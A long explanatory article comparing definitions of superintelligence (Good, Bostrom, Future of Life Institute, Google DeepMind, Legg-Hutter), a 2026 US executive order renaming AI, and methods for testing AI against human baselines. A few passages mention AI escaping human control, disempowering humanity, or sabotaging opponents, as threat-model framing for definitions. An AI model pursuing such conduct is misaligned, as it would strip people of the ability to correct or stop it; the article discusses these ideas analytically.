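# Superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans at every task, and the comparison with an alien intelligence

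## What superintelligence means and why it is compared to aliens

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at all or nearly all tasks of a stated kind, usually intellectual ones. Nobody has demonstrated such a system, and experts disagree widely about how soon anyone will. The idea dates from the 1960s, and the word has been used in this sense since the 1990s. For decades, mostly philosophers and futurists discussed it. The word now appears in company names, petitions and the title of a bill that two members of the US Congress announced in September 2026. People who warn about superintelligence often ask their listeners to imagine an alien species or civilisation arriving on Earth.

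Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are two terms related to superintelligence. Narrow AI is strong in one domain and cannot work outside it. The chess program Deep Fritz, for example, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 but could not play draughts or hold a conversation. AGI is AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks, which are tasks a person does by thinking and communicating, without using a body. An example would be software that works like a remote colleague, communicating only through messages and calls. It keeps the firm's accounts in spring, learns enough contract law by summer to redraft its leases, and does both about as well as a competent employee.

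A superintelligence would handle accounts and leases better than any accountant or lawyer, and would outperform people at nearly all other desk work. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI, gave the more extreme example of a massive cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion humans combined. That would meet anyone's definition of superintelligence, though most definitions require much less.

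Today's chatbots and AI agents fit badly into this scheme because their capability is jagged, meaning that they do very well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find easy. A model may write a working program in minutes and then misread a plain instruction about where to save it. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* classifies these systems as narrow AI, which is hard to defend when the same model can translate a letter, debug a program and explain a tax form. Jaggedness is probably partly why informed people disagree so sharply about the same systems, since their impressions depend on whether they look at the best results or the worst. Tegmark told CBS News that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted", while Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

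Jaggedness also matters for the definition. If superintelligence requires outperforming humans at *all* tasks, a system that falls short on even one does not qualify, however well it does on the rest. If it requires outperforming them at "nearly all" tasks, some failures are allowed, and someone has to decide how many.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superintelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, wrote the earliest definition of superintelligence that people still quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

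Good wanted the definition for an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than any that people could build, presumably including one better than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, with human intelligence left far behind. The definition doesn't cover how much better each new machine would be than the one before it, or how long each would take to build. An explosion depends on both, so a Gizmodo article overstated the argument's strength by calling it a simple and elegant proof.

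Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not mean his argument only as a warning, if he meant it as one at all. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, according to an extract on the reading site Bookmate. The paper already contains, in outline, what researchers now call "alignment", the work of making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend, and "loss of control", which is when humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

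The philosopher Nick Bostrom largely popularized the word "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. A machine that could calculate better than any living physicist but could not persuade a committee to fund an experiment would therefore not meet his definition.

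He also deliberately left open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious. It could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Someone who doubts that a machine could ever have experiences can still accept the definition, because it concerns only what the intellect can do.

Bostrom also answered the objection that superhuman entities already exist, since a large company can design an airliner and no individual can. He replied that companies and the scientific community are not intellects, and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, you cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could consist of many networked computers, but by his reasoning a group of AIs such as Tegmark's cluster would have to work as one intellect to qualify, not just do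 some things that no individual can.

Later that year, in an August post titled *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), he tried a different wording. The intellect now "greatly outperforms" the best human brains, where the paper had "much smarter than". This small change makes the definition easier to apply, because it doesn't require people to agree on what being smart consists of. They can set both parties a task and compare the results.

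Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) still defined superintelligence by performance, as an intellect that far surpasses humans' cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom noted that Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is clever only at chess. The definition no longer mentions the best human brains, so readers have to decide whether "humans" means typical people, the most gifted person in each field or everyone at once.

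These definitions all have three parts that can vary: the range of tasks, the humans with whom the AI is compared, and how far it must outperform them. Good required it to "far" surpass any man, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that petitions for a halt to the development of superintelligence, requires it to "significantly" outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

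Neither Good nor Bostrom could point to an example of what they defined. No human has ever met an intellect superior to ours in everything, so a speaker who wants an audience to picture such a meeting has little in history or daily life to draw on. Some speakers use an alien comparison, which is any statement that likens superintelligence to an alien species, mind or civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made one in MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he’s now scared of the tech* (2023), where he said it was sometimes as if aliens had landed. In an analogy, the source is the familiar case one reasons from, and the target is the case one wants to understand. Aliens are an odd source because nobody has met them either, and people know them only from a century of stories.

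### Executive Order 14434 and the dispute over the word

Since September 2026, readers can no longer safely assume that "superintelligence" means something like what Bostrom meant by it, at least in US government documents.

On 22 September President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would replace "artificial" with "super", saying that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy papers. The executive branch must also stop acknowledging the old terms "in any applicable setting". Agencies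 need not rewrite regulations, contracts or grants they have already issued, and statutes keep their existing language because only Congress can change them.

For now, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Mondaq, the law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of goals set by people. The definition doesn't compare these systems with humans, so both the chess program Deep Fritz and a spam filter on a federal inbox count as Super Intelligence.

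Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" and assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November 2026, and no proposal had appeared in public by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order does not specify whether anyone outside the White House will see the draft, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What’s In A Name?* (2026). On 29 November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

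Even if the government publishes a definition promptly, its use of the term might still differ from Bostrom's. Kratsios is instructed to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section. That section describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and open up new forms of creativity, with no mention of them outperforming people. He could follow his instructions and still define superintelligence as powerful, useful AI, without requiring that it exceed human ability.

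The case for the new name is partly that the old one no longer fits the technology. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, "artificial intelligence" implies mere imitation or automation of human intelligence, while today's systems help people achieve what was previously impossible. This argument has some merit, since the people who named the field seventy years ago were not describing anything like a present-day model. Hindustan Times also gives another motive, improving the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

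Hinton objected in an interview with the *Guardian* that October. He said the word has meant "smarter than people" for at least 20 years, and "you can't make it smarter than people just by calling it smarter than people", as Common Dreams reported in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He is right about the history and, if anything, understates it, since Bostrom's paper was 28 years old by then. But his claim that the word has "a very clear meaning" is too strong, because the exact requirement varies between authors and even across Bostrom's own definitions.

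Other critics have complained that the name flatters the technology. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* collects several of them, including Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, who thinks the term exaggerates what current AI can do, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls it marketing. That complaint gets weaker as the systems improve, but the confusion the name causes is a more lasting problem. Tom's Guide gives the example of a government report on the risks of "super intelligence", which could be about present chatbots, more autonomous agents, or a future system more intelligent than any human. Because the label covers junk-mail filters as well as frontier models, people who believe the best models are already close to superintelligence have as much reason to dislike it as people who think they are decades away. The definition also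 matters to legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month that Trump signed the order, and under the order's definition a ban on superintelligence would cover nearly all AI.

It is uncertain how far the new usage will spread. Arnold & Porter found that the order sets no penalty and places no obligation on private parties, although Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House regards people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops the government's voluntary AI standards, has begun to change its communications. Leaders of six technology companies have signed voluntary commitments titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

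Companies had been using the word loosely well before that. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", meaning an assistant that helps each user pursue their own goals. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is named after what it hopes to build.

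From here on, "superintelligence" (one word, lower case) means what researchers use it to mean, which is AI that outperforms humans at all, or nearly all, tasks of a stated kind. Where an author's exact wording matters, it is quoted with the author's name. "Super Intelligence" (two words, capitalized) refers only to the US government's usage. In a federal document written after 29 September 2026, it is best read as "AI" unless the document gives its own definition.

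## Choosing a definition: which tasks, which humans, by how much

Anyone who defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans has to choose which tasks count, which humans the AI has to beat, and by what margin. They also have to choose how much time, what tools and how much money each side gets, though most authors leave this out.

Two people could agree on everything an AI does and still disagree about whether it outperforms humans, because they might have different comparisons in mind. An AI that outperforms humans at translating novels might do better than a typical bilingual person, or better than the best translator alive. Critics might slightly prefer its version, or readers might stop buying human translations. The AI might take a minute or a year, and the human translator might or might not have a dictionary, an editor and a way to consult the author.

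### Which tasks count

Most authors restrict the definition to cognitive tasks (some write "intellectual" or "mental", with no clear difference in meaning). The practical reason is that an AI that surpassed every scientist and every general would otherwise not qualify until it could also lay bricks and deliver babies, so the date of superintelligence would depend on progress in robotics. The drawback is that a "general" intelligence can then lack physical abilities that every toddler has. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to a similar definition of AGI partly because "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as moving around.

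Definitions also differ in how many tasks the AI must do better than humans. The best-known wording, "essentially all cognitive tasks", comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. An early count on its website showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's newsletter lists eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the singer Kate Bush, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

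The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses the looser wording "most cognitive tasks" instead of "essentially all". "Most" could mean 51 tasks in 100, while "essentially all" could hardly mean fewer than 90, so an AI might meet the first definition long before the second. The demand contains neither wording, because the definition is in an introductory paragraph. This omission hardly matters in a petition, whose signatories are agreeing on a direction, but if a statute had the same gap, a court would have to work out what it banned.

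Some people define superintelligence by what it could do to humanity instead of by the tasks it can perform. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes swarms of autonomous AI systems that no human can control and that are "powerful enough to outcompete humanity". Sanders and Casar combine both approaches in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill. An AI counts as superintelligent if it performs well enough across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A definition based on power covers the systems its proponents fear, including one that is bad at writing poetry but very good at seizing power grids. But no one can safely check whether a system meets such a definition, and it makes "superintelligence is dangerous" true by definition, so it can't help a reader who wants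 to know whether better-than-human AI would be dangerous.

Even after people settle the list of tasks, they need to agree on how to tell who did better. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divides intellectual work into predicting what will happen and steering events towards an outcome. Anyone can score predictions against the facts. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance did better than one who gave it 60%, whatever either of them wanted. The score for steering depends on which outcome the agent was aiming for. An AI might win every election campaign it runs, but whether it would govern better than people depends on what the voters want from a government. Tasks like governing therefore need a stated goal before anyone can say that an AI outperforms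 humans at them.

### Why "every task" cannot be literal

Competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a bright eight-year-old can learn to play perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. The research group AI Impacts (2022) gives everyday examples of tasks from which people already get most of the available value, such as choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and writing down a phone number. An AI could still do these faster or more cheaply, so whether it outperforms people at them depends on whether speed and cost count.

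Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, accounts for such ceilings by ranking performance on a scale from subhuman to optimal. "Weakly superhuman" means better than all humans most of the time, "strongly superhuman" means better than all humans by a significant margin, and "optimal" means that nobody could do better. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain, so drawing at noughts and crosses doesn't disqualify it. The entry adds that the ceiling applies only to play within the rules, since a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its opponent.

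Other tasks can only be done by certain people. Only a woman can win the women's world chess championship, and only a widow can tell a bereavement group how she coped with her husband's death. An AI could play better chess or write a more moving account and still not have done the task. A definition can easily exclude these cases by counting only tasks where the result is equally good whoever produces it. Therapy, nursing and the priesthood are harder to classify, because for many people part of their value lies in having a person do them. If patients recovered faster with an AI therapist than with a human one, but more slowly once they learned it was an AI, reasonable people could disagree about whether it had outperformed the human.

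Restricting the list to cognitive tasks removes pure feats of strength and dexterity, but most jobs mix physical and cognitive work. A surgeon diagnoses, plans, cuts and talks to the family, and an AI without hands might outdo her at everything except the cutting. One workable rule is to include only work that someone could do remotely. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, uses roughly this rule for AGI in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human. He tells readers that AGI could do their job if they work mainly by computer or over the phone.

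Chance also limits how far an AI can outperform people. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, and an AI that knows the coin is fair can only put the chance of heads at 50%, as a person would. Kaj Sotala, who studied how far AI could surpass human experts, found "very real limits to prediction", though he thought AI could still improve on people substantially. Arbital defines superiority under uncertainty to mean that people should be unable to tell in which direction the AI is wrong. A superintelligence may misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no person should be able to say that its estimate is probably 10% too low. Since a human will sometimes win a single round by luck, "outperforms" also has to mean doing better on average over many rounds.

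The words "nearly all" or "essentially all" allow for these exceptions, but they also let someone defending a claim of superintelligence dismiss any embarrassing failure as one of the few that don't matter. It is more honest to name the exclusions in advance and require the AI to outperform humans at all the remaining tasks, or at a stated share of them.

### Which humans the AI has to beat

The lowest bar in common use is the median person. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, sets AGI at that level. The median is far too low for superintelligence. The median adult can't read a brain scan or speak Basque, so an AI that did either as well as a mediocre student would count as superhuman at it. *Levels of AGI* (2024), a ranking by Morris and colleagues that is also from Google DeepMind, avoids this problem at its middle levels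 by comparing the AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. At its top level, the AI outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

To outperform every human, an AI has to beat the best individual at each task. This is a stricter test than it sounds because the best individual differs from task to task. The AI has to beat Magnus Carlsen at chess and different people at contract law and comedy writing. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that there is no such thing as "human level", since people differ so much at any given kind of cognitive work. His "full AGI" performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He notes that no human has this type of intelligence, though a large group of experts would have it if combined. He reserves "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms collective human expertise.

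The argument for comparing AI with groups is that people do their hardest work in groups. An AI could be better than every living virologist and still take longer than a drug company to develop a vaccine. If we fear that AI could overpower governments, or hope that it could replace research institutes, the definition has to require more than outperforming individuals.

Yudkowsky and Soares use two different thresholds within a few sentences. In a passage quoted in the online post *Book Review*, they say they are concerned about AI smarter than any living human and smarter than humanity collectively. But they apply the term "artificial superintelligence" once an AI "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", which is a much lower threshold. Malo Bourgon, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he doesn't think there is one standard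 definition. His own was an AI better at every cognitive task than any human, and "likely every human combined". Because of the word "likely", his definition could describe either an AI that outperforms each individual human or a very different one that outperforms all humans combined.

Some disagreements about when superintelligence will arrive probably result from different definitions. Aguirre would call an AI that equals the top expert in every field but surpasses none of them full AGI, while under Sanders and Casar's summary it would count as a banned superintelligence.

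### How large the margin has to be

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill sets no margin, so an AI qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Current models arguably do that already, so on this wording the bill might ban products now on sale. Some news reports leave out "match". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes one with cognitive capabilities superior to humans' in most domains. A legislator who wants a ban to take effect before a system becomes dangerous has good reason to set the margin at zero, but the ban then covers much of what researchers call AGI.

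The Future of Life Institute's definition of superintelligence requires AI to outperform humans "significantly", which can mean two things. In statistics, a difference is significant if chance is unlikely to explain it. An AI that won 52% of 10,000 decisive chess games against the world champion would be significantly better in that sense, even though its advantage would be small. In ordinary speech, "significantly" means "by a lot", which is presumably what the signatories meant.

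Some descriptions of superintelligence give its margin over humans as a multiple, which only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, such as weight or time. In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An AI could finish a proof in a thousandth of the time a mathematician takes, but nobody can say what would make a diagnosis or a joke a thousand times better. Chess ratings partly solve this problem, since a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. Most intellectual work has no such scale, so authors who want a number for the margin tend to use speed.

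### Time, tools and cost

People do better work with more time and better tools, so the same AI can beat an expert who has an hour and lose to one who has a month and a good library. If the expert is also allowed to use AI, the comparison is with a human assisted by the best available model.

Cost affects the AI's side of the comparison more. A system that needed a billion dollars' worth of computing for each answer might outperform everyone but have little effect on the world. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the billion-dollar answer would cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. A definition with a cost limit would exclude the system at first and include it later, even though its abilities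 hadn't changed.

The same report, co-written by the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, defines superintelligence in unusual detail, as AI that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The comparison group is tens of thousands of hypothetical, well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The AI has to beat them reliably and finish at least about ten times faster, which means within a year. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of skilled labour against one year of running time. For tasks that a group would do worse than one person, such as writing a sonnet, the humans can put forward their best individual instead.

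Genewein and colleagues hold the humans' technology at its 2010 level because the human bar would otherwise keep rising as better instruments and textbooks let people do more. Without this limit, the experts could even spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem, so no AI would ever surpass "humans". They judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. History supports this judgment, since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that turned the field towards today's methods, dates only from 2012, and the AI industry was nowhere near superintelligence by 2020, even with newer computers every year.

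They also considered calling an AI superintelligent once a large group of humans working with it would do no better than the AI alone. They rejected this definition because it probably sets the bar even higher, and because it could lead readers to conclude that people would be obsolete, when humans would still have to use the AI to produce things people find worthwhile.

A bar this high has drawbacks. Nobody can run the human side of the comparison, so any verdict would depend on estimates of what 20,000 experts would have achieved. An AI could also take over most desk work while still falling well short of the bar. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system that matches experts across a broad set of tasks but doesn't surpass them would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

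This is how the main wordings compare:

| Definition | Tasks | Humans | Margin | Time, tools and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, statement | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | "Significantly" | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost every mental task | Every human | Any | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Every human | Any | Not stated |
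| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | All domains | Collective human expertise | "Far surpassing", in generality, quality, speed or other measures | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Reliably better, and about ten times faster or more | Humans get ten years and 2010 technology; no limit on the AI's cost |

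Yudkowsky and Soares's wording is probably the best of these for explaining the idea to newcomers, because it is short and doesn't rely on a vague margin over human performance. Someone forecasting what AI will do to science or the balance of power needs a definition that compares AI with organizations, and Genewein and colleagues' is the most precise of those.

### Averaging over all possible tasks

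Instead of drawing up a list of tasks, one can try to average over all of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to do this in 2007, and *From AGI to ASI*, which they both helped to write, uses it as loose theoretical backing for its definitions. The formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person or a program. Υ(π) is its score.
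- μ is an environment, meaning a small world with rules for what follows each action and rewards for doing well. A maze with cheese in it is an environment, and so is a chess match against a particular opponent.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and Σ means adding up over all of them.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2 to the power −K(μ) is the environment's weight in the total, and every extra bit halves it.
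- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An agent can have a higher score than another and still do worse on some tasks. Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, giving them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A's expected rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and agent B's are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. A's score is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.0125, or about 0.66, and B's is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.1125, or about 0.56. A is more intelligent by this measure, though B's expected reward in the third environment is nine times A's.

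Even the most intelligent agent possible can't do best in every environment. For example, two environments might look identical at the start, each with two doors, but only the left door gives a reward in one and only the right door in the other. An agent with a single try in each will get nothing in one of them, whichever door it picks. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction has the highest possible score, does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher average.

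The weights cause a more practical problem. The rules of chess take far more than 100 bits to write down, so chess counts for less than a millionth of a trillionth of a trillionth as much as an environment whose program is 100 bits shorter. In principle, an agent could lose at every game people have invented and still outscore us by doing better on very simple puzzles. Genewein and colleagues mention the option of restricting the set to tasks of current and future human interest. But with a strict cut-off, many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI no longer hold, and someone again has to choose a list of tasks. Nobody can compute the score exactly either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Still, the measure supports the idea that intelligence comes in degrees and can go well beyond ours, which is mainly what the report uses it for.

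### No free lunch, and speed of learning as an alternative

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows that every search method does equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally.

A chest with ten drawers shows why. Each drawer either holds a coin or doesn't, so there are 1,024 possible arrangements. One searcher opens five drawers from the top down. A second also opens five, but after finding a coin, tries the drawer next to it. Averaged over all 1,024 arrangements, each finds two and a half coins, because whatever the second searcher has found so far, half of the remaining possible arrangements have a coin in the next drawer. The second searcher's rule helps only if coins tend to be kept together, and it does harm if they tend to be spread out.

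Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, use the theorem against definitions of AGI that claim true generality. They argue that nobody can build an AI that is good at everything computable. They also argue that an AI with finite energy that spreads its effort over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. In their view, humans aren't general either. We specialize in what our ancestors needed, and we don't notice because we can't see our own blind spots. Even Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since a modern computer can easily play far better.

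Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis argued that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both can be right, since Hassabis means what a brain could learn in principle and the paper means what it manages to learn in a lifetime.

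Neither argument does much to weaken the definitions of *superintelligence* in the table. The theorem depends on giving every problem equal weight, and the real world is more like the house where people keep their coins together. Legg and Hutter's measure favours simple environments, which is why it can have a best agent. More importantly, a superintelligence only has to beat humans, and if we are as specialized as Goldfeder and colleagues claim, that is a modest requirement. They doubt that one AI could fold both proteins and laundry as well as two specialist machines, but a superintelligence could lose to the protein specialist and still outperform every biochemist, or it could run the specialist as a tool. They also allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it contained specialized parts and passed each job to the right one.

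The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly it learns new skills. An AI that knew nothing of Basque tax law but surpassed every tax adviser in Bilbao two days later would do very well, even though a test of its initial abilities would have counted tax law as a failure. The proposal also suits a world in which new tasks keep appearing, since no fixed list of skills can stay complete.

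This definition still leaves the four choices open. "Any task humans can do" is a claim about every task, so noughts and crosses is as much of a problem as before. The definition limits the tasks outside human ability to those with utility, but leaves "utility" for others to define. To measure learning speed, someone still has to choose which new skills to test. Speed also depends on whether one counts time or experience. A program that masters a new board game overnight by playing ten million games against itself is fast by the clock, but a child who plays decently after 20 games has learned from far less experience.

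### A system that wins 95 tasks out of 100

Suppose a panel picks 100 cognitive tasks that everyone accepts as a fair sample. An AI beats the best human at 95 of them, ties at three and loses at two. Each win is clear enough to rule out luck, but the panel doesn't record the margin or how long either side took.

The AI easily meets the loosest definitions. It outperforms all humans at "most" tasks, which satisfies the definition in the Future of Life Institute's press release. It matches or exceeds human performance on 98 tasks, so it would fit Sanders and Casar's summary. On an ordinary reading, it also exceeds every human at "almost every" mental task, which meets Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. It probably reaches Morris and colleagues' top level too, if the 100 tasks cover a wide enough range.

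The AI's two losses rule it out under any definition that uses "all" or "every" literally. Good's definition does, since it requires a machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities, and so does Bourgon's. Arbital's definition allows the three ties if the AI's performance on those tasks was perfect, but not the losses. Aguirre's "all domains" also excludes the AI if each task counts as a domain, because an AI that loses to one person also loses to any group that can choose her to compete.

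To apply the other definitions, the panel would need facts it doesn't have. The Future of Life Institute's statement requires significant wins, and Bostrom's definitions of 1998 and 2014 require large ones, so the panel would need to know the size of each win. For Genewein and colleagues, 95 victories over individuals don't show how the AI would fare against 20,000 experts given ten years, and the panel didn't time the AI. Under Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal, the panel would need to know whether the AI could learn to win the two tasks it lost, and how quickly. Legg and Hutter's measure sets no threshold for superintelligence.

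The 95% figure also depends on how finely the panel divided the tasks. If the two tasks the AI lost were each split into ten, and it lost every part, the list would grow to 118 tasks and its share of wins would drop to about 81%, with no change in what it can do. It also matters which tasks the AI lost. Few people would refuse to call it superintelligent because it lost at composing limericks and solving cryptic crosswords. But if it lost at noticing that an instruction rests on a mistake and at keeping a project on course for a year, most employers would still need a person in charge.

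## Testing whether an AI outperforms humans on every task

Nobody can test an AI on every task, because there are too many and people keep inventing more. A tester can only try a sample and use the results to estimate how the AI would do on the rest. The procedure has six steps: sample the tasks, recruit people for comparison, give both sides equal time and tools, set a pass rule, repeat the trials, and search for tasks the AI fails. Nobody has yet completed all six for a claim of superintelligence, though researchers have done most of them for narrower claims.

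### Sampling tasks and recruiting people

The tester should fix the list of tasks before seeing any results, because it is otherwise easy to choose tasks the AI does well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) bases its list on decades of research in psychology and neuroscience. In the test described in Google's summary of that work, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the AI would answer questions on each of ten mental abilities, including social cognition. The questions would stay private, because a model trained on the answers could repeat them without being able to work them out. A demographically representative sample of adults would take the same test, and the tester would see where the AI falls within the range of their scores.

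Comparing an AI with a representative sample of adults is a sensible test for AGI but the wrong one for superintelligence, because a thousand randomly chosen adults might not include a single research mathematician.

A human baseline is the measured score of real people on the same test under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires developers to report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Some published baselines would not meet that standard. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives people 100% on household chores and on a set of office tasks because people do such things routinely. That score is an assumption, and the real figure for the office tasks may be lower.

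*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a better example. It measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline.

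That makes about three people per task, far fewer than "all humans". If you draw n people at random from a profession, the best of them will on average outrank a fraction n/(n+1) of the profession. The best of three is therefore at the 75th percentile on average, and you would need 99 people to expect someone at the 99th. A model that beats the best of three experts has beaten a good expert, but thousands of others in the profession may be better than that expert.

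### Giving both sides the same time and tools

Jaffe and Sherburn took steps to make the contest fair. The experts and the models described each experiment in words rather than writing code. The same coding agent carried out every experiment, without being told whether the instructions came from a person or a model. Each side had 120 hours in total and 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

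Even so, the two sides were not equal in every respect. A run by the best model cost $282 on average, while a run by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The models could also write as much as they liked while thinking, within the 120 hours. With equal budgets, the models might do considerably better.

### A pass rule based on coverage and margin

After testing an AI, evaluators must decide whether its scores amount to outperforming humans. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) gives one of the few formal rules for this. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can harness. Its levels run from fixed office automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5.

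The rule sorts tasks into families, such as contract law or weather forecasting, and compares the AI with a team of experts in each. The margin in a family F is:

$$m(F) = \frac{q_A(F) - q_H(F)}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

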